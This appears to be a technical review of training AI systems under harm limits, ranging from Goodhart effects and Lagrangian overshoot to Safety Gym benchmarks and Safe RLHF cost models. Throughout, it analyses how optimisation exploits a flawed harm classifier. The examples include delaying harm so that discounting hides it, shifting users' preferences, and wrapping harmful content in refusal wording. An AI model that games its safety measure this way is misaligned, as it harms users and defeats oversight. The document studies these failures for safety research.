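A pass-or-fail test on single replies creates a different incentive. Suppose the company blocks every reply with a harm score above 0.5. A reply that should score 0.7 passes if the classifier gives it 0.5, and a score of 0.1 would make no further difference. Training therefore doesn't favor errors larger than a reply needs to pass. But the test doesn't limit how harmful a passing reply can be. A reply that should score 0.99 also passes if the classifier gives it 0.5, and training will favor that reply if it is more engaging.

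The chatbot's limit combines the two incentives. The classifier either marks a conversation or doesn't, so once an underestimate of harm is large enough to avoid a mark, a larger one doesn't help that conversation. But each conversation that avoids a mark leaves more of the allowance for other conversations.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly, so maximizing it does no damage. But a constant error matters under a limit. If the limit is 2 harmful conversations per 1,000 and the classifier always misses one per 1,000, true harm can reach 3 per 1,000 unless the company knows about the error and lowers the limit to match.

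### Why extreme errors matter

Training favors policies whose harm is underestimated by an unusually large amount, so the measure's typical accuracy is a poor guide to the policy that training will find. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure that equals the true goal plus an error, and examine how well the options with the highest measured values serve the true goal. Their theorems concern maximized scores, and they are relevant to a binding harm limit because engagement minus weighted harm is such a score as long as the multiplier on harm stays fixed.

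If the goal and the error are independent and both normal, the measure very slowly stops distinguishing good options from better ones among the top scorers. The result is worse if the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible. As selection for a high measure gets stronger, the goal first improves and then worsens, until the chosen options are no better than random ones. Under a power law, an error known to exceed a large amount probably exceeds it by a wide margin. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top, so it tends to overshoot by more once there, which makes poor options more common among the very highest scores.

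The shape of the error distribution also determines how well a safety margin works. Both classifiers in the table have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the company uses a margin of 0.5. The power-law errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Tempting policies tried | Chance that one passes, normal errors | Chance that one passes, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
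| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 13% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 99.9% |

Without a margin, the two classifiers would have almost the same chance for 100 policies, 90% and 87%. To reduce the power-law classifier's chance for 100 policies to 13%, the company would need a margin of about 1.7, which leaves an enforced limit of about 0.3. For 1,000 policies, it would need a margin larger than the limit itself.

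A count of marked conversations can't fall below zero, so the classifier can't underestimate a policy's harm by more than the true amount. The largest underestimates are therefore possible only for very harmful policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point that when a measure doesn't take extreme values, extreme errors correspond to extremely bad values of the true goal. They also construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the true goal falls without bound as selection gets stricter.

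Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the error to depend on the goal. When both are normally distributed, selecting for the measure still improves the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their example with a heavy-tailed error, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. The link between error and goal can therefore matter as much as how common extreme errors are.

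### Noise and blind spots

Some error comes from checking too few conversations. Even with a perfect classifier, the measured harm of a policy with true harm of 3 would have a standard deviation of 0.5 if the company checked only about 12,000 conversations. Checking new conversations can catch this kind of error, because a policy that passed by luck has only a 2.3% chance of passing again. If each of 100 tempting policies has to pass two independent checks, the chance that at least one passes both is 5%, compared with 13% for a margin of 0.5, and the second check doesn't reduce engagement. A single check of 48,000 conversations per policy halves the standard deviation and lowers the chance to about 0.3%.

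Scoring more conversations doesn't help when the classifier makes the same mistake every time. Wahi notes that testing new inputs with the same biased judge can miss a flaw that affects all of its scores. In one of Wahi's production cases, an automated process rewrote a prompt to satisfy a language-model judge. The judge's approval rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Scoring more explanations with that judge would have produced the same false improvement.

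Harm that the classifier was not built to count is a blind spot of this kind. Thind and colleagues give a small mathematical example, restated here in terms of harm. Measured and unmeasured harm each range from 0 to 1, and their sum must not exceed 1, but the limit covers only measured harm. A margin of 0.9 caps measured harm at 0.1 and is large enough to cover the unmeasured harm of 90% of random policies. But if both kinds of harm raise engagement, training leads to measured harm of 0.1 and unmeasured harm of 1, for a total of 1.1. Any margin smaller than 1 fails the same way. Karwowski and colleagues cite a more general result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that maximizing a proxy that omits some relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad.

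Delay can lower measured harm even when the classifier recognizes the harm. Constrained Markov decision processes often discount later rewards and harms. At a discount of 0.9 per turn, harm 5 turns ahead counts at 59% of its full weight, and harm 20 turns ahead counts at 12%. A chatbot that delays the same harm from turn 5 to turn 20 therefore cuts its measured harm by almost four fifths without reducing the actual harm. A company can correct this by counting harm without a discount, but harm that appears after the measurement period is still left out.

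A policy can also change its users so that a measure based on their past behaviour is no longer accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system whose recommendations adapt to a user's stated preferences but also shift them. The measure underestimated how easily those preferences would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Yet the version with the best measured value scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that was actually best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this simple model compelling evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates how a measure can be accurate for most policies and badly wrong about the one that training selects.

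### When errors are too small or out of reach

One objection is that errors in a good harm measure may be small or unrelated to engagement. The argument does fail if the errors are small for every policy that training can reach. If the classifier never underestimates harm by more than 0.1, a limit of 2 keeps true harm at or below 2.1, however many policies training tries. Adding a margin of 0.1, which lowers the limit to 1.9, keeps true harm at or below 2 and reduces engagement by only 0.05.

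A small average error is not enough, because training may push the policy toward the cases where the error is large. In Thind and colleagues' water-network problem, the learned model explained more than 99% of the variation in its training data, but the 90% margin still left violations in almost half of the cases. However, the model's accuracy made better margins practical. Several simple methods reduced violations to 7% or 8% at the largest budget, slightly better than the 10% from Thind and colleagues' own correction.

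A classifier's errors can matter even when they are unrelated to engagement. In the example with 100 candidates, the errors are random, yet one of the tempting policies still passes 90% of the time. The risk depends on whether training can reach an engaging policy whose harm the classifier seriously underestimates. If the classifier misses harm only in a language that few users speak, the chatbot can gain little from the mistake. In one of Wahi's examples, a set of policies that moves far from the starting model exploits a scoring error less than a set that stays closer, because only the closer set moves toward the error.

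Evidence also suggests that maximizing an imperfect score often does damage, but not always. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in many small simulated environments, using rewards whose errors came from a second, randomly drawn reward function. The true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased in 19.3% of the experiments.

Keeping the trained model close to the original also restricts which errors it can reach, but the mathematical guarantee is weak for rare harms. Wahi uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models to bound how much the gap between measured and true scores can grow. To guarantee with this bound that unmeasured harm rises by no more than 1 conversation in 1,000, the company would have to keep the divergence below about 0.0000005, which would allow almost no training. The actual increase may be much smaller than the bound, but the company would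 have to check before relying on that.

In some experiments, errors in the constraint make a system more cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a simulated agent that plans a path around an obstacle. Errors in its estimates of the distance to forbidden areas made it stay too far from them. It repeatedly broke its constraints only when its model of its own motion was wrong. One possible reason is that a path has to pass a check at every step, so overestimating the danger at a single step can rule the path out, while underestimating it at a single step is not enough to let the path through.

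*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) distinguishes random errors from one-sided ones. Its selection rule required a high probability of staying within a budget. With random errors of up to 30%, this stricter rule never exceeded the budget, although the chosen strategies had worse outcomes. A simpler rule without that requirement exceeded the budget in roughly 7% to 13% of cases. When the estimates consistently understated how much of the budget strategies would use, the simpler rule exceeded it in 29% to 89% of cases. The stricter rule's violations began to rise only when the bias made an over-budget strategy appear to be within budget, as premise 4 of the selection argument requires.

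## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Researchers usually test training under a cost limit in Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019, or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In one typical task, PointGoal, a small robot moves around a flat area with eight hazards at random positions. The robot earns reward for approaching a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves. It incurs cost when it enters a hazard. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and researchers usually set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode.

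In other navigation tasks, the robot must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. In running tasks, simulated bodies such as Ant, Hopper and Humanoid earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for exceeding a speed cap.

Ray and colleagues built 18 benchmark tasks and changed the layout in every episode so that a policy could not succeed by memorizing a safe route. They also trained robots without a limit to confirm that doing well at a task does not automatically make a robot safe. If the best unconstrained policy already met the limit, the task could not show whether optimization pushes policies to the edge of it. For each method, they recommended reporting the final reward, the final cost and the average cost over all of training.

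Surprisingly, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty for cost at every update, did worse in the comparison than simpler Lagrangian methods, which carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The standard example, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that restricts how much the policy can change in one update. In the version that *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used for comparison, each round of training works as follows.

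1. The robot follows its current policy for 20,000 steps while the simulator records reward and cost.
2. Two neural networks called critics learn to predict future reward and future cost from each situation.
3. Training makes an action more likely if its predicted reward, minus the multiplier times its predicted cost, is better than average for that situation.
4. The multiplier rises if average cost was above 25 and falls if it was below.

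The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy will break the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly. The delay arises because the multiplier responds only to costs the robot has already incurred, and the policy then needs several rounds to adjust.

A simple model shows how cost can overshoot a limit and then fall well below it. Suppose the limit is 25, and reward and the cost penalty balance when the penalty's multiplier is 1. Each round, the robot's cost changes by 10 × (1 − multiplier), and the multiplier rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost above the limit or falls by 0.01 for each unit below it. If cost first reaches 25 when the multiplier is 0.6, it peaks at about 41 six rounds later. The multiplier keeps rising until cost drops below 25, by which time it is about 1.66. Because this is far above 1, cost falls almost to zero before rising again.

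*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognized problem even for methods with a single multiplier. A common remedy from control engineering is to use PID (proportional, integral and derivative) Lagrangian methods, which also respond to the current excess and to how fast cost is changing. In the simple model, adding 0.05 to the multiplier for each unit of current excess, and subtracting 0.05 for each unit of slack, lowers the peak from 41 to about 32 and almost removes the drop below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that push cost off target, and treats the ordinary and PID rules as special cases of its method.

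Another approach adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so a large violation affects the policy immediately, before the multiplier adjusts. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), this reduced the multiplier's swings and brought the policy to the limit sooner.

Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, applies an extra correction whenever cost exceeds the limit. It weakens the correction where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting. On three running tasks, CSPO still took an average of 2.3 to 7.5 rounds to get back within the limit, depending on the task and on how sensitive cost was to changes in the policy.

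Because of these swings, a policy whose cost averages 25 over many rounds may be well above or below the limit in the round when its developers release it.

### Where measured cost ends up

Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on five running tasks and four navigation tasks, all with a harm limit of 25. They trained each method five times and averaged its harm scores over the last 100 of 500 rounds, leaving out extreme values. The table sorts the results of six methods, and "near the limit" means within 10% of it.

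| Method | How it enforces the limit | Tasks above 27.5 | Tasks from 22.5 to 27.5 | Tasks below 22.5 | Range of final costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Penalty that rises steeply close to the limit | 3 | 6 | 0 | 23.8–34.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Ordinary multiplier | 1 | 7 | 1 | 22.0–30.5 |
| PID Lagrangian | Multiplier with PID control | 1 | 7 | 1 | 21.4–32.7 |
| C-TRPO | Small updates among policies predicted to be safe | 3 | 2 | 4 | 15.3–34.8 |
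| CSPO | Multiplier with an extra correction above the limit | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4.8–24.5 |
| EPO | Penalty that a separate network adjusts | 0 | 4 | 5 | 10.9–25.2 |

Of the 54 results, 31 are near the limit, 8 are clearly above it and 15 are well below it. PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian each finished near the limit on seven of nine tasks, so this is the normal outcome for the most common kind of training. Each method also exceeded the limit of 25 on four tasks, so finishing near the limit is not strictly safe.

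The type of task mattered as much as the method. Fourteen of the 15 low costs came from running tasks. EPO's final cost, for example, was between 24.2 and 25.2 on every navigation task but between 10.9 and 19.2 on every running task. CPO, which had disappointing results in 2019, had final costs of 25.0 to 33.3 on the navigation tasks but only 19.6 and 18.3 on the running tasks Ant and Humanoid.

A likely reason is that extra cost adds little reward in the running tasks. If each step above the speed cap adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 lets the robot speed for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode, which can't add much distance. On Humanoid, CSPO had a cost of 18.0 and a reward of 6,497, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25.5 and a reward of 6,415. The difference in reward is within the margin of error, so the higher cost brought no measurable gain in reward. In navigation tasks, by contrast, a shortcut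 through a hazard can save a long detour.

A cost near the limit does not mean that training has found a good policy. By the boundary theorem, the best permitted policy is at the limit, but many poor policies are there too. On CarGoal, a navigation task with a wheeled robot, PID Lagrangian and CSPO both ended near the limit, with costs of 24.6 and 24.0, but PID Lagrangian had a reward of only 6.2, compared with 27.1 for CSPO.

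Experiments that change only the limit give the clearest evidence that the limit determines the final cost. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand added 0.01 to its cost whenever it strayed outside a narrow corridor to the ball. With CPO and limits of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the cost settled at the limit each time and stayed there for most of training, so the hand strayed about as often as it was allowed to. Stricter limits made the task slower to learn. These results cover one task and one training method, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

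### Two methods that stayed well inside the limit

On PointGoal, Fan and colleagues plotted slack, the distance between a policy's cost and the limit, throughout training. They believe no earlier work in the field had reported this measure explicitly. They compared their boundary-seeking method with CRPO and ESPO. CRPO improves reward while the policy meets the limit and switches to reducing cost when it doesn't. ESPO combines the two aims according to whether the changes that raise reward also raise cost.

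Their own method stayed close to the limit and earned the most reward. Both CRPO and ESPO settled well inside it.

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method uses slack. Neither CRPO nor ESPO uses the amount of slack to decide how far to move toward the limit. The boundary-seeking method removes the part of each reward-improving step that would change cost, so the slack depends mainly on a separate push toward the limit. An ordinary multiplier falls between these designs. It decreases while there is slack, which lets reward move the policy toward the limit, but it cannot strengthen this effect once it reaches zero.

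Fan and colleagues designed the boundary-seeking method to go to the limit, so its result is weak evidence that training in general leads there. The results for CRPO and ESPO are more informative. The boundary-seeking policy earned more reward and caused more harm than either of them, so the limit probably did restrict reward on this task. CRPO and ESPO still left a good part of their allowance unused, which seems to be due to how they train and not to a limit too loose to matter.

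The experiment covers only one task, and Fan and colleagues caution that it does not show how the methods would rank on others. Other methods also behave differently on PointGoal, where 10 of the 12 methods in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison finished with costs between 22.0 and 30.8.

A policy trained under a limit is therefore likely to end up at it when moving closer to the limit would earn substantial reward and the training method loosens its penalty whenever the policy is below the limit. These experiments don't support the claim that every policy ends up there. The companion chatbot from earlier sections would meet both conditions if clingy replies kept bringing users back and the company trained it with a multiplier. It could stay well below its limit if the company used something like CRPO instead, or if the last few marked conversations added little engagement.

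### Cost estimates that are too low

The simulator records every cost correctly, but training also relies on the cost critic's predictions, which can be wrong. The critic therefore provides a small-scale test of the selection argument. If training favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, the critic's predictions for the trained policy should be too low on average, even if its errors were originally balanced.

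Suppose that two actions both lead to a true future cost of 10, and that the critic is equally likely to predict 8 or 12 for each. Training picks the action with the lower prediction. That prediction is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 9 while the true cost is always 10. With ten such actions, it averages almost exactly 8. In general:

E[lowest predicted cost] ≤ lowest true cost

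The error also spreads backwards through an episode. A critic learns the cost of a situation partly from its own prediction for the next one, so an underestimate in a dangerous situation makes the situations leading to it look safer.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether the critic underestimates cost in CPO and PID Lagrangian. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, calculated its true average cost and compared that with the critic's prediction. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low for both methods across several tasks.

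The direction of the error fits the selection argument, but minimization may not be its only cause. A critic that starts with low predictions and learns slowly would also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues note that an untrained critic's predictions are likely to start too low in high-cost regions.

A remedy called MICE stores situations in which the robot's policy recently incurred cost and compares each new situation with the ten most similar ones in memory. The closer the match, the more MICE adds to the predicted cost. It also compares the critic's past predictions with the costs the robot actually incurred, and shrinks the addition when predictions become too high.

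With this correction, the critic's error moved close to zero and the policies broke the limit less often during training. This supports the view that low predictions had caused some violations. Across four navigation tasks and four running tasks, reward was similar to or higher than that of the other methods.

Making every prediction more pessimistic worked less well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. They also tried a simpler correction, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimate to the two critics making similar errors.

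### When the multiplier relies on the estimate

In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier depends on recorded costs, so if the critic's predictions are too low and the robot keeps entering hazards, the multiplier keeps rising until the recorded cost falls. This may explain why PID Lagrangian finished with a cost near 25 on most of Belouadah and colleagues' tasks, even though Gao and colleagues found that its critic underestimated cost.

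Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that save data by reusing experience from earlier versions of the policy. The critic, which predicts the policy's cost, must then judge the current policy from situations that this policy might rarely meet, which makes its errors larger. In these methods, the multiplier that sets the penalty for cost also depends on the critic's estimate. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the critic predicts 22, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

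One experiment tested SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy algorithm. On two example tasks, it compared the critic's cost predictions with the average true cost over 100 episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

The chatbot company's situation is more like SAC-Lagrangian's than PPO-Lagrangian's, because the company would set the multiplier from the classifier's output and has no running record of true harm that could push the multiplier back up.

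Wu and colleagues' correction uses several cost critics that start from different random settings and learn from the same data. Where the critics disagree, the estimate is uncertain, so training replaces their average with a higher figure, called an upper confidence bound:

cautious estimate = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose five critics predict harm scores of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. Their average is 24, which is within a limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 2.8, so adding k standard deviations gives a cautious estimate of 25.4 if k is 0.5 and 29.7 if k is 2. Both estimates exceed the limit, so either would make the multiplier rise. The safety margin is wide where the critics' predictions differ widely and shrinks as training brings them closer together.

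Without this caution (k = 0), training never produced a policy that met the limit on two of the navigation tasks. Larger values of k generally lowered the measured harm, but overly large values also reduced reward. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance from the limit to recover some of that reward. The penalty steadied training near the limit, which gave the critics more data from relevant situations and made their predictions agree more closely. The complete method matched the reward of leading methods that use only fresh data, with far fewer samples.

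The correction works only if the critics' estimates differ when they are wrong. On one of the button tasks, where the robot seldom incurred cost, the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, although Wu and colleagues designed it to. They think the cost was hard to learn because it was rare. Seriously harmful conversations are also rare, so several classifiers trained on the same few examples could give similar estimates of harm that are all too low.

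Wu and colleagues also tested their method outside the simulator, on a live advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. A policy bid on the advertisers' behalf to maximize total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. It could change only once a week. In the fourth week, their method brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method and violated the return targets at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the four alternatives. A cautious estimate therefore improved both results but did not eliminate violations.

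### How far the results carry over

Errors in a critic can also make a system too cautious. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) tested SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, on 24 combinations of robot, task, obstacles and penalty in Safety Gym. Reward and cost were combined into a single score with a fixed weight, so one critic predicted both. Both algorithms tended to give cost too much importance, and they usually learned to collect reward well only when the penalty was close to zero. Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to errors that distort the two parts of the score unequally, which can lead training to focus on whichever part is easier to learn at first. If an early error exaggerates the cost, the robot may never learn its task.

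These results concern a fixed weight rather than a limit with separate critics for reward and cost, so they don't contradict the findings of Gao and colleagues or Wu and colleagues. But they show that the direction of the error depends on how training combines reward and cost.

Many of the violations in these papers happen during training. Gao and colleagues focus on them because a real robot could injure someone while it learns. When Jain and colleagues tested their finished policies in 500 further runs, the policy trained with a limit still broke the corridor rule less often than those trained without one, and all of them completed the task at least 95% of the time. Violations during training harm actual users if a company trains its chatbot on live conversations, but if it trains the chatbot before release, they matter only if they leave the final policy over the limit.

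The most important difference from the chatbot is that the researchers always know the true cost. They can run a policy for 1,000 episodes, see that the critic is wrong and correct it. The memory in Gao and colleagues' method also depends on knowing the true cost, because it stores a situation only after the simulator has returned a cost there. They acknowledge that real costs may be noisy and suggest storing situations whose predicted total cost over many future steps is high, so that a single false reading matters less. This would help with random errors but not with a kind of harm that the measure never registers, because the memory would have nothing to store.

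## Experiments with language models trained against a harm score

Experiments with language models have no simulator to record the true harm. Researchers can still test the boundary claim by comparing the average harm score with the limit. To test the measurement claim, they also need people to judge the replies without relying on the score.

### How Safe RLHF enforces a limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a harm limit to this process.

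Their annotators first labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on safety. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

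The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which learns to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below zero. Training then maximizes the chatbot's average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score within a limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first of three training rounds and at −3 in the other two, which added a safety margin.

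During training, a moving average of the harm scores determines how the multiplier changes:

new multiplier = old multiplier × exp(step size × old multiplier × excess)

The excess is the average harm score minus the limit, so it is negative when harm is below the limit. Because the old multiplier also appears inside the exponent, the multiplier rises faster than it falls. If the multiplier starts at 1, the step size is 0.01, and harm stays 10 above the limit for ten updates, the multiplier rises to about 9.7. If harm instead stays 10 below the limit, the multiplier falls only to about 0.49, whereas the ordinary rule from earlier sections would bring it to zero. Some pressure to reduce harm therefore remains even when harm is well below the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that work with images as well as text.

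### Where the replies ended up

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B over three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. About half of Alpaca's replies had harm scores above zero. The first round moved most replies below zero, and the second further reduced the share above zero. In the third, helpfulness rose while most replies stayed below zero. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was already safe enough by then, so training maintained its safety instead of reducing harm further.

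*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) measured how far Beaver-v1 was from its harm limit of 0 and compared it with models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies. The paper's constrained version, C-DPO, ranks the two replies in a pair by their helpfulness score minus a multiplier times their harm score. Each model wrote five replies to each of 2,000 prompts.

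| Model | Average helpfulness | Average harm | Spread of harm scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model for DPO | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Training for helpfulness alone led to average harm of 12.45, so a limit of 0 restricted what the models could do. Beaver-v1 ended almost 12 points below the limit. C-DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 ended just below it, and Liu and colleagues considered it the best policy for this limit. Beaver-v1 started from an older model, so its distance from the limit may explain only part of its low helpfulness. But the two C-DPO models started from the same model, and the one closer to the limit was more helpful.

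The spread of the harm scores matters as much as their average. If the scores were normally distributed, about 49% of the replies from the C-DPO model closest to the limit would score above zero, compared with about 13% for Beaver-v1. This is the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, in which very safe replies offset unsafe ones in the average.

A developer can also find the multiplier without training the chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues had a model write several replies to each of a small set of prompts, then searched for the multiplier that would bring the average harm of the selected replies to the limit. When they used this multiplier to select replies to new prompts, average harm was again at the limit. With smaller multipliers, average harm exceeded the limit, while larger ones kept harm within it but made the replies less helpful. The pattern held for two 3-billion-parameter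 models and in a check on an 8-billion-parameter model. Although these experiments involve selection among replies, they confirm that a policy ends up at the limit when someone tunes the multiplier to put it there.

Other variants simplify training. The method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, because a chatbot already trained for helpfulness replaces the reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only to average harm above the limit. If helpfulness scores range from 0 to 10, a penalty of 100 per unit of excess harm keeps the best policy's average harm at most 0.1 above the limit. Below the limit, only helpfulness guides training, so when the limit binds, the best policy also leaves no slack.

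### A stricter limit and a test on new prompts

During training, a developer estimates average harm from small batches of replies, so a model may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this in two steps. The first is a stricter limit during training:

average harm + K × standard deviation of harm ≤ limit

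K grows when the batches are smaller, when the later test has fewer prompts or when the developer wants more confidence.

In the second step, the cost model scores the finished model's replies to prompts not used in training. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on average harm and accepts the model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

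Suppose harm scores have a standard deviation of 10, each training batch has 64 replies, the test has 4,000 prompts and the developer wants 90% confidence. With the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, K is about 0.69, so training has to keep average harm about 6.9 below the limit, while the final test requires it to be only about 0.2 below. Most of the training margin is due to the small batches, and a model that truly meets the training limit should pass the test easily.

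Chittepu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Safe RLHF at five limits, using a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test samples. Both methods produced a model that met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method did at −9 and −12. They ran a single trial, so the results can't show how often either method fails. The results also cover only whether each model met the limit, so they don't show how much slack the stricter training produced.

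Thirty trials used a smaller model with a harm limit of 0 and allowed at most a 10% chance of accepting a model that exceeded the limit. None of the 30 models exceeded it. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only about 4%. But every model also passed the safety test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

The stricter limit did not appear to make replies less helpful. For the larger language model, when the cost model scored both methods' replies as safe, the reward model scored the new method's reply higher 70% of the time. GPT-4 also rated the new method's replies better on 100 random prompts, by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and by 46% to 29% for harmlessness. A stricter limit cannot raise the highest helpfulness score that a policy can achieve, so ordinary Safe RLHF had probably not found the best policy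 its limit allowed.

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken if users start phrasing requests differently or if harmful requests become more common. It also doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses, because the test uses the same cost model as the training. People would have to judge the test replies themselves to catch that harm.

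The meaning of the limit is also less clear than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between replies, without the loss terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well. A score of zero therefore need not match the line annotators drew between safe and unsafe.

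### Checking the cost model against people

For Safe RLHF, human raters confirmed that the fall in measured harm was largely real. Crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's, and also preferred Beaver-v3 for helpfulness. The raters should not have seen such a large improvement if training had mainly taught the model to exploit errors in the cost model.

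Dai and colleagues also trained a new cost model before the second and third rounds. Researchers first attacked the latest language model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and annotators then labelled new replies to train the cost model on. Replacing the cost model makes it harder for a policy to keep exploiting the same error. The first cost model agreed with the annotators' safety labels on about 96% of test replies, and the next two on about 85% and 86%.

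The drop may mean only that the new prompts were harder. Each cost model was also tested on replies similar to those in its own training data, so these figures don't show how accurately the first cost model would have scored replies from the later policies. Testing that would show whether training had moved the policy toward the cost model's errors.

Some of the attacks produced replies that both refused and complied. When a researcher asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, discussed several kinds of weapon and then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard this as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and less harmful. Such a reply could also exploit a cost model that scores harmful text too low when it comes with the wording of a refusal. The example has no harm score, so it doesn't show whether the cost model scored this reply too low.

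*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a rival cost model trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, and compares both models' ratings with those of human experts. The 1,000 test prompts came from a set that included jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's replies as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. The rival cost model rated 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore rated as unsafe at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe.

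One explanation is that it reacts to alarming words. It flagged a reply that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, and another that called social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) "dangerous and unethical". Its training may add to the problem, because five replies to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore push a safe reply's score above zero just because the other replies are even safer.

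These counts are hard to reconcile with the average of −11.64 that Liu and colleagues found for Beaver-v1. The two groups used different prompts and may have put the scores on different scales. The experts' check also comes from a group with its own cost model to promote, so the number of false alarms deserves some caution.

The same data allow a rough test of the measurement claim, because each cost model scored one policy that had been trained against it and one that had not. If training exploits a cost model's errors, the replies that the model rates as safe should more often be unsafe when they come from the policy trained against it.

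| Cost model | Replies from the policy trained against it | Replies from the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rival cost model | 56 of 898 unsafe (6.2%) | 72 of 786 unsafe (9.2%) |
| Safe RLHF cost model | 8 of 94 unsafe (8.5%) | 13 of 230 unsafe (5.7%) |

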